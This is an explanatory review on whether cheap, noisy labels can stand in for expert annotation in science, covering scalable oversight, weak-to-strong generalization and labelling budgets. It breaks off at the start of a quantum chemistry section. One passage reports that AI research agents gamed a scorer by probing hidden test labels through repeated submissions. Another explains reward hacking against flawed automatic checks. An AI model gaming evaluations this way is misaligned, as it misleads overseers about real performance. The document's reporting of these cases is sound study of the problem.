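# Can cheap, noisy supervision replace expert annotation in science?

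## Weak labels, expert labels and the cost of checking

Most machine learning depends on labels. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, "correct" for a step in a proof, or an energy for a molecule. A model trains on many labeled examples and then predicts the labels of new ones. For everyday material, a developer can hire people to write the labels. But in much of science, only a specialist can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, and sometimes even the specialist has to wait for an experiment.

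Developers therefore train on substitutes. A weak label is cheap to obtain and known to be wrong some of the time. An expert label comes from a qualified specialist or has been checked by one. A measured outcome is a result read from an experiment or a clinical record. It can replace an expert's judgement of a final answer, but not of the reasoning behind it. A chemist who predicts the right yield for a bad reason gets the same measurement as one who understands the reaction.

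### What a check costs

One measurement of the gap between specialists and everyone else comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues built. Specialists wrote the questions. Other specialists then tried to answer them, and so did skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web. Rein and colleagues reported scores of 65% for the specialists and 34% for the outsiders. Guessing among four options gets 25%, so a clever outsider with a search engine gained nine points over guessing, and a specialist gained forty. As a test of models GPQA belongs to history. As a measurement of people it still explains why a developer can't simply pay bright generalists to do the specialists' labelling. (The specialists also missed about a third of the questions, and expert-written test sets contain errors of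 their own, which matters later for measuring reliability.)

When the check is an experiment, it has to wait for laboratory time as well as for experts. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists for *AI in Science*, a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The average saving was just under seven hours a week, a quarter of which is about an hour and three-quarters.

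These are self-reports, and the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent heavy users of AI. The survey also didn't ask whether the waiting hypotheses were any good, and a backlog of poor ones would matter little. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many of them seem worth considering. Usage logs support the survey on the narrower question of checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

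The cost of checking differs enormously between fields. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mathematics and program search a computer can verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, so a method can generate and score huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only a partial answer. Weak labels are most tempting in fields like biomedicine, where it is also hardest to find out how wrong they are.

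### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers call the general problem "scalable oversight". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for cases in which a designer can evaluate a system's behaviour correctly, but not often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The real standard might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper suggests combining "limited calls to the true objective function with frequent calls to an imperfect ...".

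They turned this into a concrete problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In the semi-supervised version, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, although its final grade depends on all of them. These attempts may be chosen at random (they proposed trying 10%), or the system may request a reward where the information would help most. Their baseline ignores every attempt without a visible reward and learns from the rest. The same baseline applies to all the cases that follow. A method that uses a million weak labels and a thousand expert labels is worthwhile only if it does better than the thousand expert labels alone.

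Scalable oversight in this sense means getting good supervision for less money and less expert time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) later defined the term differently, as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. In that case the overseer can't give the right label at any price, and the remedy is to make the overseer more capable. In the paper's experiments, people who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better on the tasks than either the model or people alone. But *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of human and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

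Both definitions are still in use, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes them side by side. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats them as two practical difficulties under one name: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate at all. The first difficulty is the relevant one for most of the science here, because a radiologist can read a scan and a laboratory can run an assay, but neither can do it a million times. From here on, "scalable oversight" has its 2016 meaning.

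Another option is to keep the weak overseer and change how the model learns. This approach, called weak-to-strong generalization, tries to get a strong model to generalise correctly from a weak supervisor's flawed labels. Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong, contrasts it with strengthening the supervision and argues that researchers should mix the two freely. Weak-to-strong generalization is the subject of the next section.

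### Where weak labels come from

The sources vary a good deal, and so do the mistakes they make.

- Other models' judgements. A language model grades an answer, or a smaller model labels data for a larger one. This costs almost nothing per label, but models that learned from similar text tend to make similar mistakes.
- Heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that somebody writes down once and a computer applies everywhere. Amodei and colleagues mention DeepDive, a system whose users supply rules that each generate many weak labels. A rule that fails on one sentence will fail on every sentence like it.
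- By-products of routine work. Hospitals write reports and record diagnoses in order to treat patients, and a developer can reuse the records as labels for the scans. The records contain what the doctor needed to write down, which may leave out something visible in the image.
- Approximate calculation. A fast, rough method computes a property of a molecule that an accurate method would take far longer to compute. Its errors usually have a direction, too high for some classes of molecule and too low for others.
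- Non-experts, such as crowd workers or students, who may be careless on easy examples and helpless on hard ones.
- Specialists' partial judgements, where each expert can speak to only a piece of the question.

The last of these, a label that only rules out an answer, can still be used to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a specialist can't say which is right but can reliably rule out one that belongs to her own field. Machine-learning researchers call this a complementary label. Suppose also that she is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong answers. A model will then pick the ruled-out option in a third of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, so its error rate is three times the rate at which it picks ruled-out options. If it picks them on 10% of questions, it is wrong on 30% and right on 70%, and this can be worked out without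 anyone supplying a full answer. The estimate is less precise than one from ordinary labels, and in this example it takes about four times as many complementary labels to estimate accuracy equally precisely. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of performance from complementary labels, and two further estimators that combine many of them with a few ordinary ones.

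### Random and systematic error

How often a source is wrong matters less than one might expect. What matters more is whether its mistakes are independent of each other.

If five labellers each answer two-choice questions correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. The figure rises to 90% with nine labellers and 98% with twenty-five. This is random error, meaning label error that is independent across examples or labellers and so averages out. But if the labellers all learned from the same faulty textbook and make exactly the same mistakes, their majority vote is right 70% of the time, however many there are. This is systematic error, which recurs on the same kind of example, so more labels do not remove it.

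Real labellers are usually somewhere in between. Suppose they are all wrong for the same reason on a fifth of the examples, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, so testing them one at a time would not distinguish this case from the first. But the majority of five is now right only 79% of the time, and adding more labellers can't raise that above 80%. Measuring agreement doesn't reveal the problem either, because the labellers agree perfectly on the examples they all get wrong, which makes those labels look like the most reliable in the dataset. Only an outside check, by an expert or an experiment, exposes these errors.

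The non-specialists' 34% on GPQA shows how much the accuracy of a crowd's vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If 34% of non-specialists chose the right answer to each question and the other 66% split evenly among the three wrong options, a large enough crowd would score 100% by taking the most popular answer. That is unlikely, because a hard question usually has one wrong answer that appeals to people who half understand it.

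The number of extra labels needed to compensate for random error can be calculated. Suppose the two classes are +1 and −1, and the correct labels for some kind of example average *m*. If a labeller flips each label with probability *e*, the average shrinks to (1 − *e*)*m* − *em* = (1 − 2*e*)*m*. The individual labels vary about as much as before, so the signal is smaller but the noise is about the same. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a signal half as large takes four times as many observations to detect. Random error at rate *e* therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

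| Random error rate | Labels needed, relative to correct labels | Highest price worth paying, as a share of a correct label's price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64% |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36% |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16% |
| 40% | 25 times | 4% |
| 45% | 100 times | 1% |

At a 50% error rate, labels are coin flips, and no quantity of them helps. At lower error rates, they are often worth buying. If a specialist charges $50 a label and a crowd worker charges $1, the crowd worker's labels are the better buy even at a 40% error rate, as long as the errors are random.

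The rule depends heavily on that condition. It also assumes that both classes have the same error rate and that any single correct label provides only a little information about the pattern the model has to learn. Where one correct label would be enough to learn the pattern, noise does relatively more harm than the table shows. The rule doesn't cover systematic error, because the average of the labels then converges on the wrong value, and a larger dataset only makes the model more confident in that value.

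### Reward models and automatic checks

Several of the later cases concern language models that reason at length before answering, and for these the label is usually a score.

A reward model is a model trained to produce such scores so that a person doesn't have to. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer. Its training data are fairly cheap, since one verdict covers a whole solution, but it gives full marks to a lucky guess. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. It can locate the step where a solution went wrong, but its training data must include a verdict on every step from somebody able to follow the argument.

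Supervising each step can be worth the extra expense. Lightman and colleagues found that it can beat supervising only the outcome in mathematics, a result that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites. But the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and code, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), and open-ended work often lacks steps with checkable answers.

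Evaluators can also easily score the answer while believing they are scoring the reasoning. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested this on hallucination detectors, which are programs for flagging a model's false output and are closely related to reward models. They replaced the final answer in each solution with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. In a second test, they deleted the steps that stated the answer. A detector that judged the reasoning should have performed about as well as before. Several performed very differently, which suggests that much of their apparent skill came from the answer.

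Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model. A language model produces N answers to the same question, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If the language model is right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts include at least one right answer 97% of the time, so choosing well can raise accuracy well above 30%. But if the reward model systematically overrates some type of wrong answer, a larger N gives that type more chances to appear and be selected.

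Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check instead of a learned judge. The model attempts a problem, the check accepts or rejects the answer, and training makes accepted answers more likely. The check may compare a number with an answer key, run a program against tests, or pass a proof to a proof checker. "Verifiable" means only that such a check exists. The check can still be flawed, for example if an answer key contains errors or a test misses a bug. Training against a flawed check can be worse than learning from flawed labels, because the model searches for answers that the check accepts, whether or not they are correct. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when no dirt is visible can sweep the dirt under a rug.

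### Three uses of a label

Whether weak labels can replace expert labels depends on what the labels are for, and there are three uses to consider.

The first is training, where random error is tolerable at the prices in the table, and a model may become more accurate than the labels it learned from. Systematic error is the main worry because the model can learn that too.

Curation means choosing, by a stated rule, which weakly labelled examples to train on, and the rule often relies on weak labels. An obvious rule is to keep only the examples on which all the labellers agree. With five independent labellers who are each right 70% of the time, this keeps 17% of the examples, and 99% of the labels it keeps are right. With the partly shared mistakes described above, the same rule keeps 61% of the examples, but only 67% of those labels are right, compared with 70% if one labeller labels every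 example.

Experts are hardest to replace when measuring the result. Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set are systematically wrong, and a model has learned from labels with the same fault. That model can score 100% on the test while being right 90% of the time, and a model that is always right will score 90%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that people want AI most in domains where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to obtain, but need human judgement to be confident that it works there. A developer who has replaced the experts in training, and perhaps in selection as well, may still need some expert labels to measure the result, and whether that takes fifty labels or fifty thousand matters a great deal in practice.

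## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker models

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found that large language models trained on a smaller model's labels often become more accurate than the smaller model, even though those labels include its errors. In this work from OpenAI, the small model stood in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, but the results also apply where a small model is used as a cheap source of labels.

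### The three-model experiment

Each experiment needed a task with known answers and three models, all pretrained on large amounts of text but not yet trained on the task.

1. The weak supervisor is a small model. It trains on correct labels for half of the dataset, then labels the other half and makes some mistakes.
2. The strong student is a large model that trains on the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is the same large model, trained on correct labels instead.

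The accuracies of the three models give the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered is 0.5. A score of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a negative score means the student did worse than its supervisor. Because the score is a ratio, 0.5 can mean a gain of fifteen points or of one, and a small fluctuation in accuracy can change it a lot when the supervisor and the ceiling are close together.

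Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. They tested them on 22 text-classification datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and simple science. Even when the supervisor was very weak and the student much larger, the score was above 0.2, and the largest students often scored above 0.5.

Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move. The share of the gap recovered could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. The third task was reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Students usually recovered about 0.1 of the gap on this task and almost never more than 0.2. The paper lists the difference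 between reward modelling and text classification as an open question. The difference matters for science because judging a research plan looks more like choosing the better of two replies than like answering a quiz question.

The chess results also show a weakness in the measure, which compares the student with its supervisor rather than with the student's own ability before training. Some students of much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any training on puzzles. Such a student could still get a positive score by outperforming its supervisor.

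Several fixes helped on some tasks but not others. One was to train a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last and each labelling data for the next. This helped in chess, gave small improvements on text classification, and gave none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the score by 0.1 to 0.2.

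The largest gain on text classification came from an added confidence loss. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it normally measures how far the student's answers are from the labels. The added part strengthens whatever answer the student currently favours. In effect, the student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

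Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student leans towards yes, and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student further towards yes, against the label. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the labels before its own answers strongly affect the target. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median score rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training, perhaps because their own answers were less reliable.

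### Why a student can beat its teacher

Part of the explanation is that a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task. The labels then only have to indicate which task to do, and even fairly inaccurate labels can do that. But this doesn't explain why the student doesn't also learn the labels' mistakes, which training pushes it to reproduce.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a mathematical answer. Its running example is classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives it no label. The rule mislabels the same reviews every time, so the earlier calculation for random error doesn't apply.

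The argument goes as follows.

1. Decide which examples count as neighbours. For reviews, two texts are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other.
2. Look for wrongly labelled examples with correctly labelled neighbours. The rule gives "an incredible waste of two hours" a positive label and "a horrible waste of two hours" a negative one. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing.
3. Suppose the student gives neighbours the same answer. It now can't match both labels. If it accepts the wrong one, it also gets the correctly labelled neighbour wrong, and this counts against it in training.
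4. If most labels are correct and the wrong ones are well connected to them, the student makes the fewest training errors by rejecting the wrong labels.

The word "expansion" describes how well connected the two groups are. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled reviews from one class, making up a share *p* of them. The data have expansion *c* if the neighbours of that set always include more than *c* × *p* of the wrongly labelled reviews in the class. (The theory needs this only for sets that some version of the student could produce, which makes it possible to estimate *c* from a sample.)

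For example, suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of a class and *c* is 0.8. The student is right on 97% of the correctly labelled examples, and gives the neighbours of those examples the same answer. Those neighbours include more than 77.6% (0.8 × 97%) of the mislabelled examples, so the student corrects the teacher's errors on them. The student's total error is at most 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 22.4%, or just under 5%, compared with the teacher's 10%.

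The general theorem bounds the student's true error by quantities that can be estimated. Let *e* be the teacher's error rate, *d* the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels, and *r* the share of examples on which the student is inconsistent with the neighbours. Then, provided that *d* and *r* are not too large,

true error ≤ *d* + *e*(1 − 1.5*c*) + 2*er*/(1 − 2*e*)

Without any assumption about neighbours, the best available bound is *d* + *e*, which cannot show that the student beats the teacher. When *c* is above zero, the theorem also implies that a consistent student cannot imitate the teacher perfectly, because such a student would have *d* = 0, *r* = 0 and a true error of *e*, which would violate the inequality.

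So the data must meet two conditions. In each class, the teacher must be right more than half the time. The mislabelled examples must also be close, by the student's measure, to correctly labelled examples of the same true class. An instrument that misreads every compound in an isolated chemical family breaks the second condition, because the neighbours of each mislabelled compound are mislabelled too.

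The result also depends on the student model. A student that assigns a separate weight to each word can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and copy the rule exactly, learning nothing else, while one that works from a pretrained representation of meaning can't isolate those two words so easily. The student doesn't have to be perfectly consistent. A version of the theorem covers students that treat most examples like most of their neighbours, but it requires a stricter form of expansion.

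This qualifies the earlier distinction between random and systematic error. The rule's mistakes are entirely systematic when reviews are grouped by vocabulary, but they are scattered among correct labels when reviews are grouped by meaning. A student model that groups reviews by meaning can average the mistakes out much as if they were random, so whether more labels can help depends partly on the student.

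Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, using a simple classifier on top of a pretrained sentence representation. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the measured expansion was 0.85. The theorem bounded the student's error at 5%, and the worst of five students was wrong 4% of the time. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and expansion was only 0.50. The bound was 37%, so it did not guarantee any improvement over the rule, and the worst student was wrong 35% of the time. The students also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, with errors of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

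The theory separated the class where correction happened from the class where it didn't, which is encouraging. But the test was small and used a very simple teacher, and the method for finding the worst-connected set is a heuristic that might miss it. Measuring expansion also requires knowing which labels are wrong, so a laboratory can't check the condition without at least a sample of expert labels or measured outcomes. A later case, on gene perturbation, applies the neighbourhood idea to biology.

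### How students learn the mistakes

The students in the OpenAI experiments copied some of their supervisors' errors. Under plain training, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which they could do only by repeating some of the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error in the labels while holding their accuracy fixed. They represented each science question as a list of features taken from a language model, and trained supervisors that could use only some of them. The student could use all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until their accuracy matched the supervisor's, the student became much more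 accurate than its labels.

The student also copies more of the supervisor's errors as training continues. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. On text classification, the performance gap recovered was 0.10 higher when training stopped at the best point according to correct labels rather than weak labels. This was cheating in the study's setup, which assumed that correct labels were unavailable, but a laboratory with a few hundred expert labels could legitimately use them to decide when to stop.

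Correct labels also helped after training on weak ones. A large model was trained on weak labels and frozen, and a simple final layer was then fitted to correct labels. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% when the same layer was fitted to the original pretrained model and 82% when the whole model was trained on correct labels. Weak training had apparently organised the model's internal representation around the right distinction, even where its answers were still wrong.

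*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses artificial data containing easy signals, hard signals and noise. The weak model can learn only the easy signals, but some examples carry both kinds, and it labels these correctly because of the easy signal. A stronger model trained on these labels can then learn the hard signal and apply it to examples where the weak model could only guess.

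The student outperformed the weak model when it had enough examples. The weak model scored 85%. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student fitted every label by memorising noise and scored about the same as the weak model on new data, which is called harmful overfitting in the paper. With 2,000 examples, it also fitted the labels but clearly outperformed the weak model. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then lost accuracy as it fitted the remaining wrong labels.

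A test on altered images of handwritten digits showed the same pattern less clearly. With 500 examples, the student scored 84.6% and its teacher 86.1%. With 1,000, the student led by 88.3% to 85.9%, and with 2,500 its lead shrank to 0.7 points. The students' scores varied by one to four points between runs, so only the gain at 1,000 can be distinguished from this variation. The proofs cover small networks on artificial data, so the figures of 75 and 2,000 are not guidance for a real dataset.

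*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It treats a pretrained model as a mixture of ways of answering, called concepts. The ideal model for a task uses the same concepts in different proportions. Weak labels contain some information about the right proportions, but they distort each concept. In this framework, training a strong model directly on weak labels produces a blend of two biased sources, the pretrained model's proportions and the distorted concepts. More labels make the result more stable but no closer to the truth.

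The paper also analyses label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weak answers and then writes its own. This keeps the concepts intact but gets their proportions wrong, so some error remains here too. A third, idealised procedure does converge on the truth. It identifies the concepts in both sources, then combines the strong model's concepts with the weak data's proportions. The paper tests a simple version of all three methods by teaching a model to adopt a persona. Training on weak answers made the model's answers less accurate, refinement kept the accuracy but conveyed the persona incompletely, and the third method did well on both. According to the paper, the third method probably would not be practical for something like mathematical reasoning.

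Plain training failed most clearly on mathematical reasoning. Somerstep and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on solutions to school-level word problems written by three smaller models, and it learned no mathematical reasoning. Training on refined solutions worked better, but not as well as training on solutions from the more capable GPT-4o.

This is compatible with the neighbourhood theory, which guarantees only that a student can make fewer errors than its teacher, whereas *Limitations of refinement methods* examines whether the errors ever disappear. The tasks also differ. A yes-or-no label gives the student one bit to match or contradict, while a written solution also includes a chain of steps, and a student that imitates it learns the bad steps along with the good ones.

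### Using weak labels only where they are needed

If some weak labels do harm, a strong model might do better if it isn't trained on them for questions it can already answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested this at Alibaba in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. (This Lang is not the author of the neighbourhood theory.) They first gave the strong model school science questions with known answers, taken from another dataset, and recorded which ones it got right. They then used this record to train a classifier that estimates the probability that the model can answer a new question correctly.

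When the estimate was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, which the method had first adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The student had 14 billion parameters, and the two teachers were GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The table gives the performance gap recovered on three of the datasets from the OpenAI experiment: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense reading (CosmosQA).

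| Teacher and dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.8-billion model, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 1.8-billion model, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion model, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective training gave the best result in every row of the table, but its margins in accuracy are smaller than they may appear there. On SciQ with the better teacher, the selectively trained student scored 90.6%, compared with 88.1% for plain training and a ceiling of 93.4%. The confidence loss is not a safe default, because it made the student worse than its teacher on BoolQ when GPT-2 supplied the labels.

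Some of the advantage comes from the extra correct labels, which the rival methods didn't have. In one control, the classifier was trained alongside the student but never used to choose labels. That alone raised the score on SciQ from 0.45 to 0.64, and on CosmosQA from 0.21 to 0.30. Choosing the labels and smoothing them produced the rest of the gain, which was a modest part of the total on SciQ and most of it on CosmosQA.

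The method also relies on a classifier to predict which questions the student model will get right, and its predictions were less reliable on questions unlike those it was trained on. One measure is the chance that the classifier ranks a question the student gets right above one it gets wrong, where 50% is a coin flip. After training on the school science questions, the figure was 89% on SciQ and 79% on BoolQ, but 48% on mathematical word problems. A classifier trained on the word problems reached only 69%. The classifier trained on science questions therefore did not generalise to mathematics, although Lang, Huang and Li describe it as generalising across tasks and difficulties. Anyone using the method in a specialist field would probably need questions with correct answers from that field or a similar one.

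### AI agents looking for better methods

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents, models that plan and run experiments by themselves, to search for better methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes how nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one problem, with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, the kind of task on which the OpenAI students had done worst. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

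One of the methods the agents found uses the neighbourhood idea to select training data. It takes the strong model's representation of each example and scores the weak label partly by whether nearby examples have the same label. Training on the best-scoring half of the data recovered 0.75 of the gap. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler rule, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the weak model was most confident. Their rule helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The agents' rule uses information from the strong model as well as the weak one, though it would still keep a cluster of examples that all had the same wrong label.

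The best results transferred only partly to new tasks. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, two tasks the agents had not used in their search. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's answers from before training, which were much poorer for code.

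A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, that method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the search, so the one that recovered 0.97 may never have been tried in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's opinions too crudely, by asking it for a one-letter choice. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

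The 0.97 is also somewhat suspect because the agents could submit predictions for scoring against the test questions' correct labels as often as they liked, though they couldn't see the labels themselves. Some agents trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some changed the answer to a single question, resubmitted, and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but repeated scoring against correct labels still guided the whole search. A scientist running a similar search in another field would also need correct labels.

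### What the small teachers leave out

A small model's mistakes may not resemble an expert's. Burns and colleagues pointed out that large models learn from text written by people, and may therefore be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. They have had much less exposure to the kinds of mistakes small models make. A strong model trained on a field's literature may easily reproduce a specialist's misconceptions, because the literature contains them. In that case, weak-to-strong generalization would be harder with human supervisors than the experiments suggest. Burns and colleagues proposed testing this by using schoolchildren as supervisors.

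The student may also have seen the answers in pretraining. Questions like those in SciQ almost certainly appeared in the text that the GPT-4 models learned from, so the weak labels may have helped the student retrieve something it had read. An image recognition experiment tested this. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were vision models that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a performance gap recovered of 0.58. A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a performance gap recovered of 0.42. So a student can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, but it needs a representation in which similar cases lie close together. It may lack such a representation for a cell line or a protein family unlike anything in its training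 data.

The experiments also don't account for cost. The weak supervisor learned its task from correct labels, which could have been used to train the strong model directly. A later experiment used some of the same text-classification tasks to compare ways of spending a fixed budget.

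## Many cheap labels and a few accurate ones: text classification and quantum chemistry

If a correct label costs $1 and a weak label costs $0.10, a developer with $256 can buy 256 correct labels, 2,560 weak ones, or some of each. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared these options on yes-or-no language tasks, largely the same ones that Burns and colleagues had used. An expert's label would usually cost far more than $1, but the experiment depends only on the ratio between the two prices.

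### Dividing a fixed labelling budget

The weak labels came from a half-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen-1.5, which had trained on 8,000 correct labels for each task. Those correct labels would cost $8,000 at the stated price, but the budgets exclude them. The strong model, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama-3, trained first on weak labels and then on correct labels for a separate set of examples. In both stages, Mallen and Belrose held back some labels to decide when to stop training, and they counted those labels in the budget.

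On average over five tasks, the best way to spend the money changed with the amount:

- Up to $64, it should all go on weak labels. Sixty-four correct labels are too few to train on, and the model is still improving with each extra weak one.
- From $256 to $512, a mixture beats either kind alone. There is enough money for the weak labels to do nearly all they can, but not enough to train on correct labels only.
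- From $1,024, it should all go on correct labels.

The earlier rule for random error would not predict this switch. If weak labels cost a tenth as much as accurate ones, the rule favours them at every budget, as long as fewer than about 34% of them are wrong. But a small model's errors are partly systematic, so the benefit of adding more of its labels levels off, and a developer with more money reaches that point sooner.

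The next table shows the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three of the tasks. The middle column shows results with a short prompt added, described below.

| Budget | Weak then correct labels | The same, with a short prompt | Weak share of the labels at the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
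| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

The last column gives weak labels as a share of all labels, not of spending. At $257, a 90% share means about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so the money is split almost evenly. At $1,025, a 30% share takes up only 4% of the money, so this row is consistent with the advice to buy only correct labels from about that budget upward. The optimum is also not very sharp there, since two variants of the method also reached 82% at $1,025 with 90% weak labels.

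The short prompt is two solved examples placed before every question in training and testing. It added five percentage points with a $65 budget and none with $257, and the three-point gain with $17 is well within the variation between runs. It made little difference whether the two examples had correct labels. Prompting without any training gave 58%, which was the best result available for $5 but did not improve with more money.

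Mallen and Belrose also tried getting correct labels for the examples on which the strong model was least certain after the weak stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, but the developer has to pause between the two stages while somebody labels the chosen examples. The confidence loss from the OpenAI experiments didn't help.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the ability of the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3, but they brought out most of the ability of the 70-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, the fewest that the company's training service accepted, though its other training may have made these questions easy. So the budget at which weak labels stop being worthwhile probably falls as models grow.

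That conclusion applies most clearly to tasks the model can already do. Mallen and Belrose think the model could already do theirs, because a few dozen labelled questions were often enough to improve its answers to unrelated ones. This may not be true of tasks in a specialist field. They didn't study how to reach accuracy above 99%, because errors in the test sets would have hidden the differences.

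### Two ways to calculate an energy

In quantum chemistry, the work of producing either kind of label can be measured in computer time, and the models usually start with no knowledge of the subject. The label is the energy of a molecule for a given arrangement of its atoms. Energies determine whether a reaction will go ahead or whether a drug will bind to a protein. They follow from the Schrödinger equation, but the computer time needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

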